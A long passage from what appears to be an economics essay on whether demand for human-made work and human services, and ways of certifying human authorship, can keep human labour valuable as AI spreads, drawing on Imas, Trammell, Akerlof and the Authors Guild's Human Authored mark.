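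The extra staff were expensive at first. Starbucks' operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, fell to 8.2% in early 2025, and its finance chief put this partly down to the additional labour. But a café can afford another barista even if each customer values the extra service only slightly. If a café serves 1,000 people a day and pays $200 for an extra eight-hour shift, the shift costs 20 cents a customer. If the café makes $3 on each sale before wages, 67 more customers a day would also cover the shift. Abel and Johnson could not rule out a premium of a few cents on the end of a story, and a premium that small could pay for a barista in a busy café.

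Status is unlikely to explain any of this, since almost anyone can afford a coffee. Customers more likely liked the seats, the service or the friendly note. Starbucks could test whether the barista matters apart from speed by adding one in randomly chosen cafés and using equipment to shorten the queue by the same amount in others. If sales rose more in the cafés with the extra barista, customers would be responding to the person as well as the speed.

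### Paying to reach a person

In *Human*, Gorsht describes spending 14 minutes trying to get past a company's AI support line. Gorsht then typed "human" into the company's website chat and learned that human support came with a plan starting at $29 a month. The story is weak evidence of how common such charges are, since Gorsht does not name the company and builds AI tools for a living.

If other firms do the same, human help will become a luxury in the sense that poorer customers go without it. The fee still wouldn't show that customers want a person for status. Other people don't see a support call, and somebody who pays for one usually has a problem the chatbot couldn't solve, such as a bill that needs an exception to the rules. If the company let its chatbot make that exception, the customer might not want to pay the $29 for a person.

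A company that sells access to people can profit from keeping its free chatbot frustrating, because customers have less reason to buy the paid plan if the chatbot solves their problem. But the charge may also reflect real costs. Gorsht cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner that AI will settle 80% of common customer service problems without human help by 2029. The remaining calls would probably be the longest and most difficult, and each would cost more to answer.

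Events are another possible example. Gorsht went to three conferences in one year, remembers none from before 2020 selling out as fast, and thinks people were paying to be in the room. That may be right, but people mostly go to conferences to meet other attendees. Their demand supports venues and organisers, and is only partly for the work of the speakers or staff.

### Trust, care and legal responsibility

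Suppose a human therapist charges $150 an hour and an AI one costs $20 a month. Few clients tell their friends what they pay for therapy, so showing off wealth can't explain much of this gap. A client may doubt that the AI gives good advice, which is hard for them to judge. They may want a professional who can lose their licence or be sued after a serious mistake. Or they may want another person to listen to them, however good the AI's advice is.

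These reasons would respond differently if conditions changed.

| Reason for wanting a person | Everyone else gets one too | AI company accepts full liability | AI advice proves more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing wealth | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Trusting the advice | No change | May fall | Falls |
| Having someone to hold responsible | No change | Falls | May fall |
| Wanting another person's care | No change | No change | No change |

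Demand that comes from doubts about quality may disappear as AI improves, even if those doubts are strong now. Demand that comes from legal responsibility may also shrink. If clients paid lawyers only to check and sign contracts that AI drafted, there would be work for far fewer lawyers than if lawyers wrote every contract. Insurers could reduce demand further by covering losses from AI mistakes. Where the law requires a qualified person, paying for one doesn't show what clients prefer, because they have no choice.

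Gorsht, who works on software that drafts and reviews contracts, expects the paralegals who do well to be those whose judgement clients trust. But a client who pays for judgement wants a better contract, and would have little reason to pay a paralegal if AI's judgement were better. Ruth's attachment to her painter is different, because a better portrait made by a machine would not replace the attention that went into hers.

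The desire for care seems the most lasting reason to prefer a service performed by a person, and it has nothing to do with social rank. It is strongest where the worker responds to a particular person, as a nurse or childminder does, and probably much weaker where a stranger answers a question about a phone bill.

Some services do let buyers show off. Guests at Celia's party can see whether waiters or machines serve the drinks, and can guess that waiters cost more. The waiters need some training, as Veblen's butler did, or guests may think she hired whoever was cheapest. If every household on the street could afford waiters, Celia would need something more expensive, such as a string quartet, to stand out.

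### When one buyer's gain is another's loss

If people value human attention partly because others have less of it, one buyer's gain is partly another's loss. The best-known evidence on how much people care about relative position comes from Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, who gave a 12-question survey to 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. The income question offered a choice between earning $50,000 a year while others earn $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000. Harvard Magazine reports that 48% gave up the higher income to stay ahead.

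The choice was hypothetical, and people at one public health school are hardly typical. Respondents could also have a reason to choose the $50,000 that has nothing to do with pride. Even if goods cost the same in both worlds, other people's time would cost more in the second. In the first world, $50,000 pays for two years of another person's work at the going wage, while in the second, $100,000 pays for six months. Harrod's argument therefore implies that anyone who mainly wants human services is better off with the lower income, whatever they think about rank.

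Later surveys suggest that relative position matters more for some goods than for others. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes a study of a random sample of Swedes in which income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety were not. Cars and car safety come in the same purchase, so relative position can matter for one aspect of a purchase and not for another. A family that hires a tutor may similarly care how their child ranks in exam results but not in enjoyment of the lessons. *Mea Culpa* also quotes a study that found relative position mattered considerably for holidays and insurance, so positional and non-positional goods are not sharply divided.

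*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects the use of such surveys, arguing that the answers depend on how researchers set up the questions and on what respondents know. It also argues that people's real choices show that they care more about what their income can buy than about their rank. But real choices are ambiguous too, because someone who works overtime to afford a house near a good school is earning more in absolute terms in order to outbid other buyers.

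Tutoring shows how the harm can arise without vanity. Suppose ten families have children competing for two places at a selective school, and a tutor costs $1,000. Each family values what its child would learn at $600, and would pay another $500 to get ahead of the others or to avoid falling behind if they hire tutors. Since the total of $1,100 is more than the tutor costs, all ten families hire one. Their children's chances are then the same as before, and each family has paid $1,000 for something worth $600 to it. Free AI tutors would not end this race if parents believed a human tutor gave their child an extra edge.

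### Taxing the race

Frank calls this kind of harm a positional externality, a cost that one person's spending imposes on others by changing how they compare. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that the harm goes beyond hurt feelings to include large economic costs that other people can't easily avoid. That matters because the philosopher John Stuart Mill held that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. The paper proposes a remedy modelled on pollution charges, which let a factory pollute as long as it pays for the damage.

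In the tutoring example, the charge would be $500, the total cost that hiring a tutor imposes on the other families. A tutor would then cost $1,500, and families who value one at $1,100, including the advantage, would stop hiring. A family that valued the learning alone at $1,300 would still pay, because the lessons and the advantage together would be worth $1,800 to it. The charge therefore discourages only the families who would not have hired a tutor without the race.

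No government could work out the right charge for every service. Frank has instead proposed a progressive consumption tax, which taxes what a household spends in a year and applies a higher rate to those who spend more. A household that earns $300,000 and saves $100,000 would pay tax on $200,000. The tax office would not have to decide whether a butler was for comfort or for show, which is the idea's main attraction but also a weakness. A rich family that paid for a full-time nurse for a disabled parent would face the same rate as one that paid for a butler, unless the law exempted care.

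The case for a tax is stronger when more of the demand comes from a desire for rank. People also value a teacher's or a nurse's attention for itself. Spending for that reason does others little harm beyond raising the price, and a tax would make people buy less of something they had good reason to want. Surveys about cars and income can't show how much of the demand for human services is of this kind, and the share is probably very different for exam tutors and hospice nurses.

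Another reply is that status spending pays workers. The luxury firms in Bagwell and Bernheim's model would pay a tax out of their profits, but wages make up much of the price of most human services. A tax on butlers would probably reduce the number of butlers employed. A similar tax would do less harm to a famous singer who charges $1 million for a private party but would have sung for half as much.

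Some writers also think Hirsch was too pessimistic about competition for scarce things. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, calls Hirsch's conclusions needlessly gloomy. Nye, in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, argues that this competition helps spread the benefits of growth. It could do so through wages, since private chefs earn more when rich households compete to hire them.

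When a rich household hires a private chef for status, it pays the chef's wages, but other people also go without whatever the chef would otherwise have made, which might have been lunch for a school. This loss is large when there is plenty of other useful work for the chef to do. If machines had taken over the school kitchen and the chef's best alternative was unemployment, other people would lose much less.

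## How can human origin confer status if buyers cannot verify it?

A household that hires a private chef can see who is cooking, but visitors looking at a portrait can't see who painted it. The owner gains status from the painter's work only if the visitors believe a person painted it. A buyer who wants a human-made portrait for her own satisfaction can visit the studio and watch the painter work, but one who wants status has to convince guests who know that an AI version costs $30 and looks much the same.

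### How well people can tell

In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures and asked readers which ones a person had made. Human artists had made 24, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to digital illustrations, and image generators had made the other 26. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of the 11,123 people who took the test. The median score was 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. People recognised the human pictures 63% of the time but mistook the AI pictures for human work 42% of the time. Those who described art as their job or greatest passion averaged only 66.9%.

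People were especially likely to think a person had made the picture they liked best. They judged their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. AI had made about half of the favourites that people took for human work. Buyers may therefore be easiest to fool about the pictures they most want to buy.

Disliking AI art did little to stop people from mistaking it for human work. Among the respondents who disliked it most, who might seem the most likely customers for human-made art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did so thought a person had made it.

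Readers did no better with poems. Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people read five poems by well-known poets and five by an early version of ChatGPT. The readers identified the source correctly 47.3% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than the poets' poems.

The people who took the picture test volunteered, and they knew that some of the pictures came from AI. Shoppers without that warning probably look less carefully. The blog's organiser also removed AI pictures with obvious defects, which made the test harder than a random sample would have been. But image generators have improved a great deal since 2024, so removing those pictures probably matters less now.

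How reliably a buyer can pick out human work by eye also depends on how many of the pictures for sale come from AI. Suppose she is as accurate as the people in the test and buys only pictures that look human-made to her. If half the pictures on a website come from AI, 60% of her purchases will be human work, but that share falls to 14% if nine in ten come from AI.

### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how a market can collapse when buyers can't tell good items from bad ones. His example was used cars. Buyers who can't spot a bad car, or "lemon", will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find this price too low and keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer even less.

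The same thing could happen to human-made work. Suppose an AI illustration sells for $10, which just covers the seller's costs. Buyers would pay another $20 if they were certain that a person had drawn it, and it costs a person $25 to draw one. If a share h of the illustrations sold as human-made really are, buyers will pay 10 + 20h dollars.

| Share that is really human-made (h) | Price buyers will pay | Human illustrator's profit per item |
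|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30 | $5 |
| 90% | $28 | $3 |
| 75% | $25 | $0 |
| 50% | $20 | −$5 |
| 0% | $10 | −$15 |

Honest illustrators leave once h falls below 0.75. If 100 of them each sell one picture, they can still cover their costs with 33 fakes on the market, but the 34th pushes the price below $25. After they leave, only fakes remain, and buyers who realise this pay $10. The trade in human work disappears, although buyers would pay $30 for a real drawing that costs $25 to make.

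In practice illustrators' costs differ, so the market would shrink in stages, and people who draw partly for pleasure would last longest. Buyers may also overestimate how much of the work is genuine, which would keep honest illustrators in business until a scandal exposed the mistake. Buyers' own judgement helps them only a little in identifying human-made pictures. At the accuracy people showed in the picture test, the genuine share of pictures that look human-made would reach the 75% mark only if two-thirds of all pictures on sale were human-made.

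A certificate that everyone trusted would restore the $30 price. Since the drawing costs $25, the certificate can cost at most $5 an item. It also has to be hard to fake, because a seller of AI pictures who obtained one would gain $20 on each sale. If inspectors caught one fake in a hundred, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed $2,000 to deter cheating.

McGurk and Khachaturov give a similar condition, in which certification must cost a human maker less than the premium and faking it must cost an AI producer more. A $12 certificate would work by that rule, since the premium is $20, but the illustrator would lose $7 on each drawing because the rule omits the extra cost of making the work by hand. They expect the condition to become harder to meet, because a growing premium makes cheating more profitable and better imitations make it easier.

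Akerlof's buyers want to know what they are buying, and so does Ruth. Celia wants her guests to believe that a painter made her portrait. A convincing fake would serve her as well as a real one, so she has little reason to check the seller's claim and might even help to hide the truth. A certificate can protect the status of human work only if onlookers trust it too, and few guests will check it.

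### The Human Authored mark

Books have one of the more developed certification schemes. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, owns a trademarked "Human Authored" logo that authors can put on a book's cover or copyright page. It began offering the logo to members in January 2025 and later opened the scheme to other authors and publishers. More than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. British authors can get the logo through the Society of Authors.

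To get the logo, an author signs a licence promising that a person wrote the text. Non-members also pay $10 a title and prove their identity through an outside company. Each book then gets a number in a public database. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows authors to use AI to correct spelling and grammar, compile an index or think of a title, but not to rewrite whole sentences. It discourages using AI to develop characters or plot, even if no AI-written text ends up in the book.

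The Authors Guild does not check the text before issuing the logo, because it knows of no "truly reliable way" to test for AI writing. It relies on the author's promise and the threat of legal action. An author who lies breaks the licence, infringes the trademark and may be committing consumer fraud. The Guild also limits authors to ten titles a year unless it gives special permission, which hinders anyone mass-producing books with a chatbot.

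The scheme's $10 fee is well within the cost limit in the illustration example, since it comes to two cents a copy for a book that sells 500 copies. But a cheat pays the same fee, so it deters hardly anyone. The main deterrent is the risk of exposure under a verified name. The Guild replies to critics that publishers also take authors' word that their books are original. The comparison is only partly fair, because an editor who suspects plagiarism can look for the earlier book, while AI-written text usually has no original to find.

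In Indie Author Magazine's *US, UK Author Societies Join Forces to Help Identify Human-Authored Works*, the publishing expert Jane Friedman worries less about scammers than about legitimate authors. An identity check can stop someone who uses an invented name, but it can't show how a real author wrote a book. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes a cover artist who swore that the work involved no AI and turned out to be lying. An author can also sign a false promise in good faith. Mia Ballard might have done so if, as she says, a friend used AI on her novel without telling her.

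The mark may also hurt authors who don't use it. In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, Friedman quotes an author who asks whether shoppers will assume that AI wrote every book without the logo. That assumption becomes more reasonable as more human authors sign up, so a voluntary scheme could gradually become a requirement. The Guild agrees that AI-generated books should also be labeled, and has campaigned since 2023 for a law requiring it.

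The more common the logo becomes, the less status it can give a book's owner, although a buyer like Ruth would find it just as useful.

### Records, reputation and live performance

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has published a technical standard for attaching a record of a file's history to pictures and other files. The record can list who issued it, how the file changed and whether AI was involved, and a cryptographic seal lets software detect later tampering. McGurk and Khachaturov point out that such a record does not establish what the person contributed. An illustrator could copy an AI picture from a second screen, and the record would accurately show three hours of drawing. Buyers can't conclude anything from a missing record either, because anyone can take a screenshot of a picture and get a new file without the history.

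Makers can also film themselves working or keep their drafts. But somebody has to watch the video, and ten minutes of a checker's time at $30 an hour would use up the $5 that the illustrator can afford. A portrait painter charging $900 could easily pay $30 for an hour of checking. AI can also generate sketches and video, so a checker may need to ask for a live demonstration.

Relying on reputation is cheaper, since buyers trust makers they already know. It works best when the maker has a lot to lose. An illustrator who sells 100 drawings a year at $30 each earns $500 after costs. If she secretly sold AI pictures instead, she would earn $2,000. If customers found out after a year and stopped buying, she would have been better off staying honest only if she had planned to stay in business for more than four years. If her name let her charge $40, she would earn $1,500 a year honestly or $3,000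 by cheating, so honesty would pay better after two years. Reputation therefore protects buyers of famous artists' work better than buyers of cheap drawings, and it doesn't help newcomers, whom buyers don't yet know.

Live performance is the most convincing evidence of human origin, because the audience watches the person do the work. Celia's guests don't need a certificate to know that a string quartet is playing. But the performance doesn't show them who composed the music, and a singer can mime to a recording. A video of the concert is much weaker proof, since AI can generate video. Painters can offer some of the assurance of a live performance by inviting customers who live nearby to sittings.

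### Labels on AI work

Governments can instead require labels on AI work. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has done so since 2 August 2026, though companies whose AI systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, AI companies must put machine-readable marks in the images, audio, video and text their systems generate, and make sure that people can detect them. They must also design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious, which should help customers who want a human adviser.

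People and firms that use AI professionally have a separate duty to label deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, audio or video that could be mistaken for real people, places or events. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

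EU law doesn't require a visible label on much of the AI-generated work that human makers compete with. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) give fantasy novels and ordinary product descriptions as examples of AI-generated text that needs no such label. The AI company must still put a hidden mark in the novel's text, but readers would need a detection tool to find it. AI translations don't need even the hidden mark, because the guidelines count them as standard editing, so the law gives human translators little help. Films, music and art that contain deepfakes need only a discreet notice. Art Basel notes that galleries and auction houses don't have to label AI art unless it meets the definition of a deepfake.

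Marking also has technical limits. Companies have to meet the standards for marks only as far as technically feasible, and the guidelines treat metadata, information stored alongside a file's content, as a less robust method. Metadata also disappears when a studio prints a picture on canvas. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. A seller who wants to pass off AI work as human-made can look for a tool from a company that ignores the rules.

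Even a perfect marking system would not prove human provenance. The marks show how a work came about, not who created it, and the guidelines advise companies not to process information about the creator for this purpose. A buyer who finds no mark learns, at best, that AI did not generate the file, but not whether a particular painter did the work or how long it took.

Labelling could still help honest makers by removing some of the fakes. Suppose 100 human illustrations compete with 100 AI ones sold as human, so the human share h is 0.5 and honest illustrators lose money. If labels exposed 80 of the fakes, h would rise to 0.83, and the illustrators could stay in the market. But if there were 500 fakes, exposing the same proportion would leave 100, and h would still be 0.5. Because AI makes fakes cheap to produce, their number may grow until a detection rate that once worked is no longer enough.

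### Verification as labour infrastructure

Most of these schemes aim to inform buyers. McGurk and Khachaturov argue that governments should treat verification as labour infrastructure, meaning a system workers need to earn a living. If buyers pay extra only for work they can verify, an illustrator who can't prove that she drew a picture earns no more than an AI seller. Whoever runs the verification system then has power over her income. McGurk and Khachaturov add that this argument does not depend on their wider forecast about how AI will divide the economy.

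Suppose an online marketplace has verified an illustrator's work for five years. If she can't take that record with her when she leaves, she has to start again as an unknown, so the marketplace could raise its fees until they took nearly all of the $5 she earns on each drawing. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want workers to be able to move their records between platforms. They also want independent audits of any system that scores workers on how human they seem, because such systems could discriminate or penalise honest people by mistake.

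They also think verification should describe how a person took part in the work, not just try to detect AI in the result. For work that mixes human and AI effort, they propose a test called constitutive human presence. Work passes if the person's judgement, attention, accountability, authorship or relationship with the customer is an essential rather than incidental part of what the customer is buying.

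The test leads to different answers from the other rules.

| How an author uses AI | Human Authored mark | EU rules on the text | McGurk and Khachaturov's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling | Allowed | No mark needed | Passes |
| Has AI rewrite whole chapters in a new style | Not allowed | Hidden mark | Fails if readers are paying for her prose |
| Writes every sentence, but AI invented the plot | Against the spirit of the scheme | No mark on her own sentences | Fails if readers are paying for her story |
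| Checks and takes responsibility for a legal guide drafted by AI | Not allowed | Hidden mark, but no visible label | Passes if readers are paying for her legal judgement |

The last case is the best argument for the test. Someone who buys a legal guide may reasonably care more about who takes responsibility for the advice than about who wrote it. By the same reasoning, a therapist could use AI to write up notes, but not to choose each reply to a client who wants another person's attention.

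How much AI use buyers will accept depends on why they buy, and buyers of the same thing have different reasons. If a painter uses AI to plan the background of a portrait, a customer who wants the painter's attention to her mother's face may not mind, but another might want every decision to be the painter's. A certification logo on the back of the canvas has to apply the same standard for both. Buyers may also be stricter than that standard, since even slight AI involvement lowered bids in Mandel and Imas's auctions.

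McGurk and Khachaturov's proposal for describing roles could avoid a single verdict on whether a product is human-made. A record would identify the author, the reviewer, the person legally responsible and the person who dealt with the customer, and list the stages AI carried out. Customers could then apply their own standards. But a detailed record is harder to read than a logo, and Celia's guests are even less likely to study it.

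### Cost, privacy and exclusion

McGurk and Khachaturov accept that sellers can fake authenticity, but expect buyers to adapt in two stages. At first, wealthy buyers rely on makers they know or commission directly. As imitations improve and personal contacts no longer suffice, certifiers and trusted brokers take over. Drawing on the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni, they expect such institutions to appear when the gap between what sellers claim and what buyers can check is large, the market is big enough to cover the institutions' fixed costs, and buyers can coordinate. Fine art and novels could plausibly meet these conditions. Stock images probably don't, since many subscribers bought AI pictures that the site had labeled as AI.

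Protecting privacy is a harder problem. A company could verify a writer's work by recording her screen and keystrokes, but she would have to accept constant surveillance to earn the premium. McGurk and Khachaturov want certifiers to collect only the evidence needed to support a claim, and never to monitor workers' emotions. The human rights group WITNESS (2025) likewise told the European Commission that any disclosure under Article 50 must preserve privacy. But collecting less evidence makes cheating easier. The Authors Guild asks writers for a promise and proof of identity. It does not monitor them while they work, so a false promise is difficult to expose.

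McGurk and Khachaturov also warn that certification could exclude workers who are poor, informally employed, migrants or in the Global South, even when their work depends most on a human being. This seems less serious for a carer, whose clients can see who is helping them, than for a potter in a poor country who sells to strangers online. Fees and identity checks that are trivial for an American novelist could keep that potter out, and buyers might then mistake the pots for factory goods. McGurk and Khachaturov want these workers to help design and govern the schemes. That could lower the barriers, but the checks would still need funding.

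They describe their own claim that verification affects workers' bargaining power as "normative and under-tested". A marketplace could test part of it by giving free certification to randomly chosen sellers in some product categories and to none in others. Comparing certified with uncertified sellers would show whether certification raises earnings. Comparing uncertified sellers across the two sets of categories would show whether it lowers the earnings of those without it.

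## Could demand for human-made goods keep human work valuable?

A certificate can help an illustrator keep customers who want human work, but it can't create more of those customers. The value of human work as a whole depends on how much people spend on it once machines can make almost everything else. Imas expects people to spend a great deal. His "relational sector" covers goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. It includes painters and live musicians, but also much larger occupations such as nursing and teaching.

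### Why richer people might buy more human work

Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% today. Americans eat more than they did then, but people can only eat so much. As food became cheaper, people spent a smaller share of their income on it, and workers moved into factories and then into services. Economists call this shift structural change. Imas expects AI to make many more goods as cheap as food has become, leaving people with money to spend on other things.

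What they buy next depends on income elasticity, the percentage change in spending on a good when income rises by one per cent. Suppose a family earns $50,000, spends $5,000 on human services, and has an income elasticity of 1.5 for them. If its income rises by 10%, its spending on these services rises by 15%, to $5,750, and their share of its income rises from 10% to about 10.5%. If the elasticity stayed at 1.5 while income grew tenfold, human services would take almost a third of the family's budget.

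Price changes can also raise the share of spending that goes to human work. Suppose a barber and a shirtmaker both earn $20 an hour, a haircut takes half an hour and a shirt takes an hour. A family that buys ten of each spends $100 on haircuts and $200 on shirts. Machines then cut the time needed for a shirt to 15 minutes, and wages double. Ten haircuts now cost $200 and ten shirts cost $100, so the share of the family's $300 that goes to haircuts rises from one-third to two-thirds. This rise in the relative price of haircuts is known as Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol. The family also earns twice as much as before, and the resulting change in what it buys, called the income effect, matters more to Imas's argument.

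Imas argues that human work would have a high income elasticity because people satisfy their appetite for food quickly but never stop comparing themselves with others. He cites Hobbes and Rousseau on the wish to rank above other people, and the French critic René Girard, who argued that people want things because others want them. Imas's own evidence is superiority-seeking, a desire he expects human-made goods to satisfy better than AI-made ones.

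This explanation fits Omar's portrait better than a nurse's care, which is scarce but not positional. For most of the relational sector, Imas's argument therefore depends on people wanting more human care as they get richer, for reasons that have little to do with rank. That may be true, but his experiments with T-shirts and prints did not test it.

Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* that Imas "didn't arrive at optimism easily". In an earlier essay, Imas described how AI could shrink the economy. Workers who lost their jobs would have no money to spend, while the owners of the machines would already have everything they wanted. He thinks hard-to-satisfy desires make this less likely, because the owners would keep spending on other people's work.

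### What past growth shows

Imas relies most on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), who modelled how spending moves between agriculture, manufacturing and services. They fitted the model to household surveys from the United States and India and to postwar data from 39 countries. Imas reports that income effects explain over 75% of structural change and price changes explain the rest. The 2020 working paper version gives a figure of over 73%, for the shifts in employment that the model predicts.

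Comin and colleagues also found that the income effect does not fade as people grow richer. Households at different income levels in their data shifted towards services at about the same rate, whereas many earlier models assumed that this shift would level off. Imas's argument concerns people much richer than anyone in the data, so it depends on the effect persisting at higher incomes. Economists disagree about the size of the effect, however. Timo Boppart, using American data and a different model, concluded that supply and demand contributed roughly equally to the shift towards services.

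A larger difficulty is that services include phone contracts and bank transfers, and few customers care whether a person handles those. Services have also employed so many people partly because machines could not do the work. The data can't show whether people in 1990 wanted a human bank clerk or just wanted to withdraw cash.

Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, comes closer to the question by looking at how much labour goes into what people buy. Using data on all kinds of US consumer spending, he found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Economic growth should therefore raise the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, but he also found that technology had pushed it down. He did not measure whether buyers cared that a person did the work, so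 a household that moved from instant noodles to restaurant meals would count the same whether it wanted a waiter or only better food.

Imas also cites an American spending survey in which the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth in 2022, with a wider gap for eating out, entertainment and education. These and similar sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans. The figures show that rich people buy more of what human workers currently provide, but they support a forecast about AI only if the rich would keep choosing people when a machine could do the same job for much less.

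### How a mild preference could dominate spending

The economist Philip Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, doubts that human work will keep its share of income, but he begins with an example in which it takes almost everything. Forethought, a research institute, published the essay in March 2026, a few weeks before Imas's. Suppose a typical person gets this much satisfaction from what they consume:

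u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the amount of machine-made goods each person has, L is the amount of human work they receive, and e is about 2.718. However much people consume, they can't get more than 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods or more than 1 unit from human work, so they could live well without any human work.

L stays at 1, because the number of workers per person can't grow, while machines produce more and more. Prices settle in proportion to the satisfaction one more unit brings, since otherwise buyers would get more for their money by switching. At K = 5, another unit of machine-made goods adds 0.067 to satisfaction and another unit of human work adds 0.37. People buy five units of machine-made goods and one of human work, so the ratio of their spending on the two is 0.34 (5 × 0.067) to 0.37, and human work takes 52% of the total.

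At K = 10, people have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want, so another unit adds almost nothing to their satisfaction. One unit of human work therefore costs as much as 810 units of machine-made goods, compared with a tenth of a unit at K = 1. Human work takes 99% of people's spending, although it provides only about 6% of their satisfaction.

In this example, human work is also a luxury at any given time. When K is 5, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys none, the average person spends about half their budget on it, and the share rises towards five-sixths for the very rich. Hubmer found the same general pattern among American households.

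### What happens when machines make new goods

The example assumes that machines make more of the same goods. Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who makes the same assumption. The economist reasons that people will soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, but a song will always need a singer, so people will eventually spend all their money on songs. A thousand years later, people spend almost none of their money on songs. Trammell's main explanation is that inventors came up with cars, smartphones and other things that no number of horses could replace.

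He changes the formula to allow for this:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^−L)

N can be read as the number of kinds of machine-made goods, with K spread evenly among them. Each kind, like human work, can provide at most 1 unit of satisfaction, but there can be any number of kinds. If N grows in step with K, people always have one unit of each kind and never get tired of any of them. Another unit of machine-made goods then adds as much satisfaction as another unit of human work, whatever K is, so human work's share of spending is 1/(1 + K).

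| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share spent on human work if machines make only the old goods | Share spent on human work if new goods appear in step with K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 5 | 52% | 17% |
| 10 | 99% | 9% |

*Calculated from Trammell's two formulas, with L = 1.*

The starting shares differ because the old goods have ten times the weight of human work in the first formula, while the second formula at K = 1 has only one other kind of good, with the same weight as human work. The more important difference is that as K grows, human work takes over the economy in one column and almost disappears in the other, though people like it exactly as much in both.

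The human share still declines with half as many kinds of goods, so that N is always half of K. It is 21% at K = 10 and 3% at K = 100. But if N grows only as the square root of K, machines must make 100 times as much before people have ten times as many kinds of goods. In that case, the human share falls from 50% at K = 1 to 40% at K = 4, then rises to 69% at K = 25 and 99% at K = 100. So the outcome depends on whether invention keeps pace with production, and nobody has measured that for an economy with advanced AI.

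In a later interview with Imas and Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited research by the economist Chad Jones showing that the share of the economy spent on computing had been falling, even as the number of transistors grew perhaps a trillionfold. For decades, the supply of computing grew faster than people found new uses for it. But Patel also noted that the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips have come out. AI has created new uses for computing faster than factories can supply it.

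Trammell also compares human work to a brand. No rival can copy Coca-Cola's identity exactly, and its maker can limit supply to whatever amount earns the most. Yet the original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, because other firms kept inventing drinks that people liked about as well. Trammell admits that human identity may prove stronger than a brand. People pay more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch computers play, and he finds it hard to imagine this ever changing for football.

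The kinds of goods that people invent matter as much as the number. *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences* (Struck and Velic, 2019) models how workers could have kept a substantial share of income through centuries of automation. In the model, demand moves towards increasingly sophisticated goods. This protects workers as long as the newer goods need them, but Trammell is considering a time when machines can make those goods too. People could also invent new kinds of human performance and service, but Trammell thinks the possibilities are much narrower because they are limited to what humans can do.

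### Time, land and wealth

Some things that people buy also cost them time. Trammell points out that he would pay to avoid watching most films, because he has better uses for the two hours. The same could happen to human services, and he gives a formula for it:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

Here L is the share of a person's time that goes to human services and N is the quality of the machine-made alternative. If N is 2, then once K passes about 0.7, an hour with machines gives more satisfaction than an hour with a person, so people choose no human services even if they are free. Trammell expects passengers to feel this way about taxi drivers when a driverless car is more pleasant. He applies the same reasoning to space at home and to appetite, since each human-cooked dish takes the place of a better machine-made one.

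This objection is weaker for some kinds of human work than for others. Ruth's portrait takes up a little wall space and hardly any of her time. A client who wants a therapist to listen may be glad to spend the hour, though Trammell would reply that the client might still prefer to spend it on something else. He also notes that one hour can contain a great deal of human work, as when a violinist plays a piece that took years to master.

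Another objection is that people who have all the ordinary goods they want can spend the rest of their money on scarce things that need little labour, such as beaches, historical artefacts, quick routes through crowded places, or patented products. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of the American economy, about the same as all arts, entertainment and recreation, at 1.1%. Wages in arts and entertainment come to less than 0.6%. Imas accepts that land, energy and computing power may also absorb a lot of income, and claims only that human work will get a substantial part.

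Many scarce goods are also positional, which weakens Imas's appeal to comparison. Trammell's examples are weapons, marketing and legal services. In a lawsuit, each side cares how its legal team compares with the other's. If AI doubles the legal work each side can afford, neither gains an advantage, but neither can safely stop paying. So even if people never satisfy their wish to get ahead of others, they may still spend the money on machines. The same is true of bigger houses, which Frank considered the typical positional good.

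Trammell adds that rich people can compete by owning things instead of consuming them. They buy sports teams, newspapers and famous hotels, sometimes giving up part of the return they could earn elsewhere, and some want to be higher on the list of the world's richest people. Veblen thought the rich had to spend to show their neighbours how rich they were, and a published ranking of billionaires removes much of that need. Some of this ownership still supports human work, since a football club has to pay its players, but a rich person who wants only to own the most can put everything into machines that build more machines.

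People who compete this way also save more, so over time they would hold more of the world's wealth, and their tastes would have more influence on what the economy produces. Trammell concludes that once machines can build machines without human help, two such rivals could in principle drive labour's share of income to zero.

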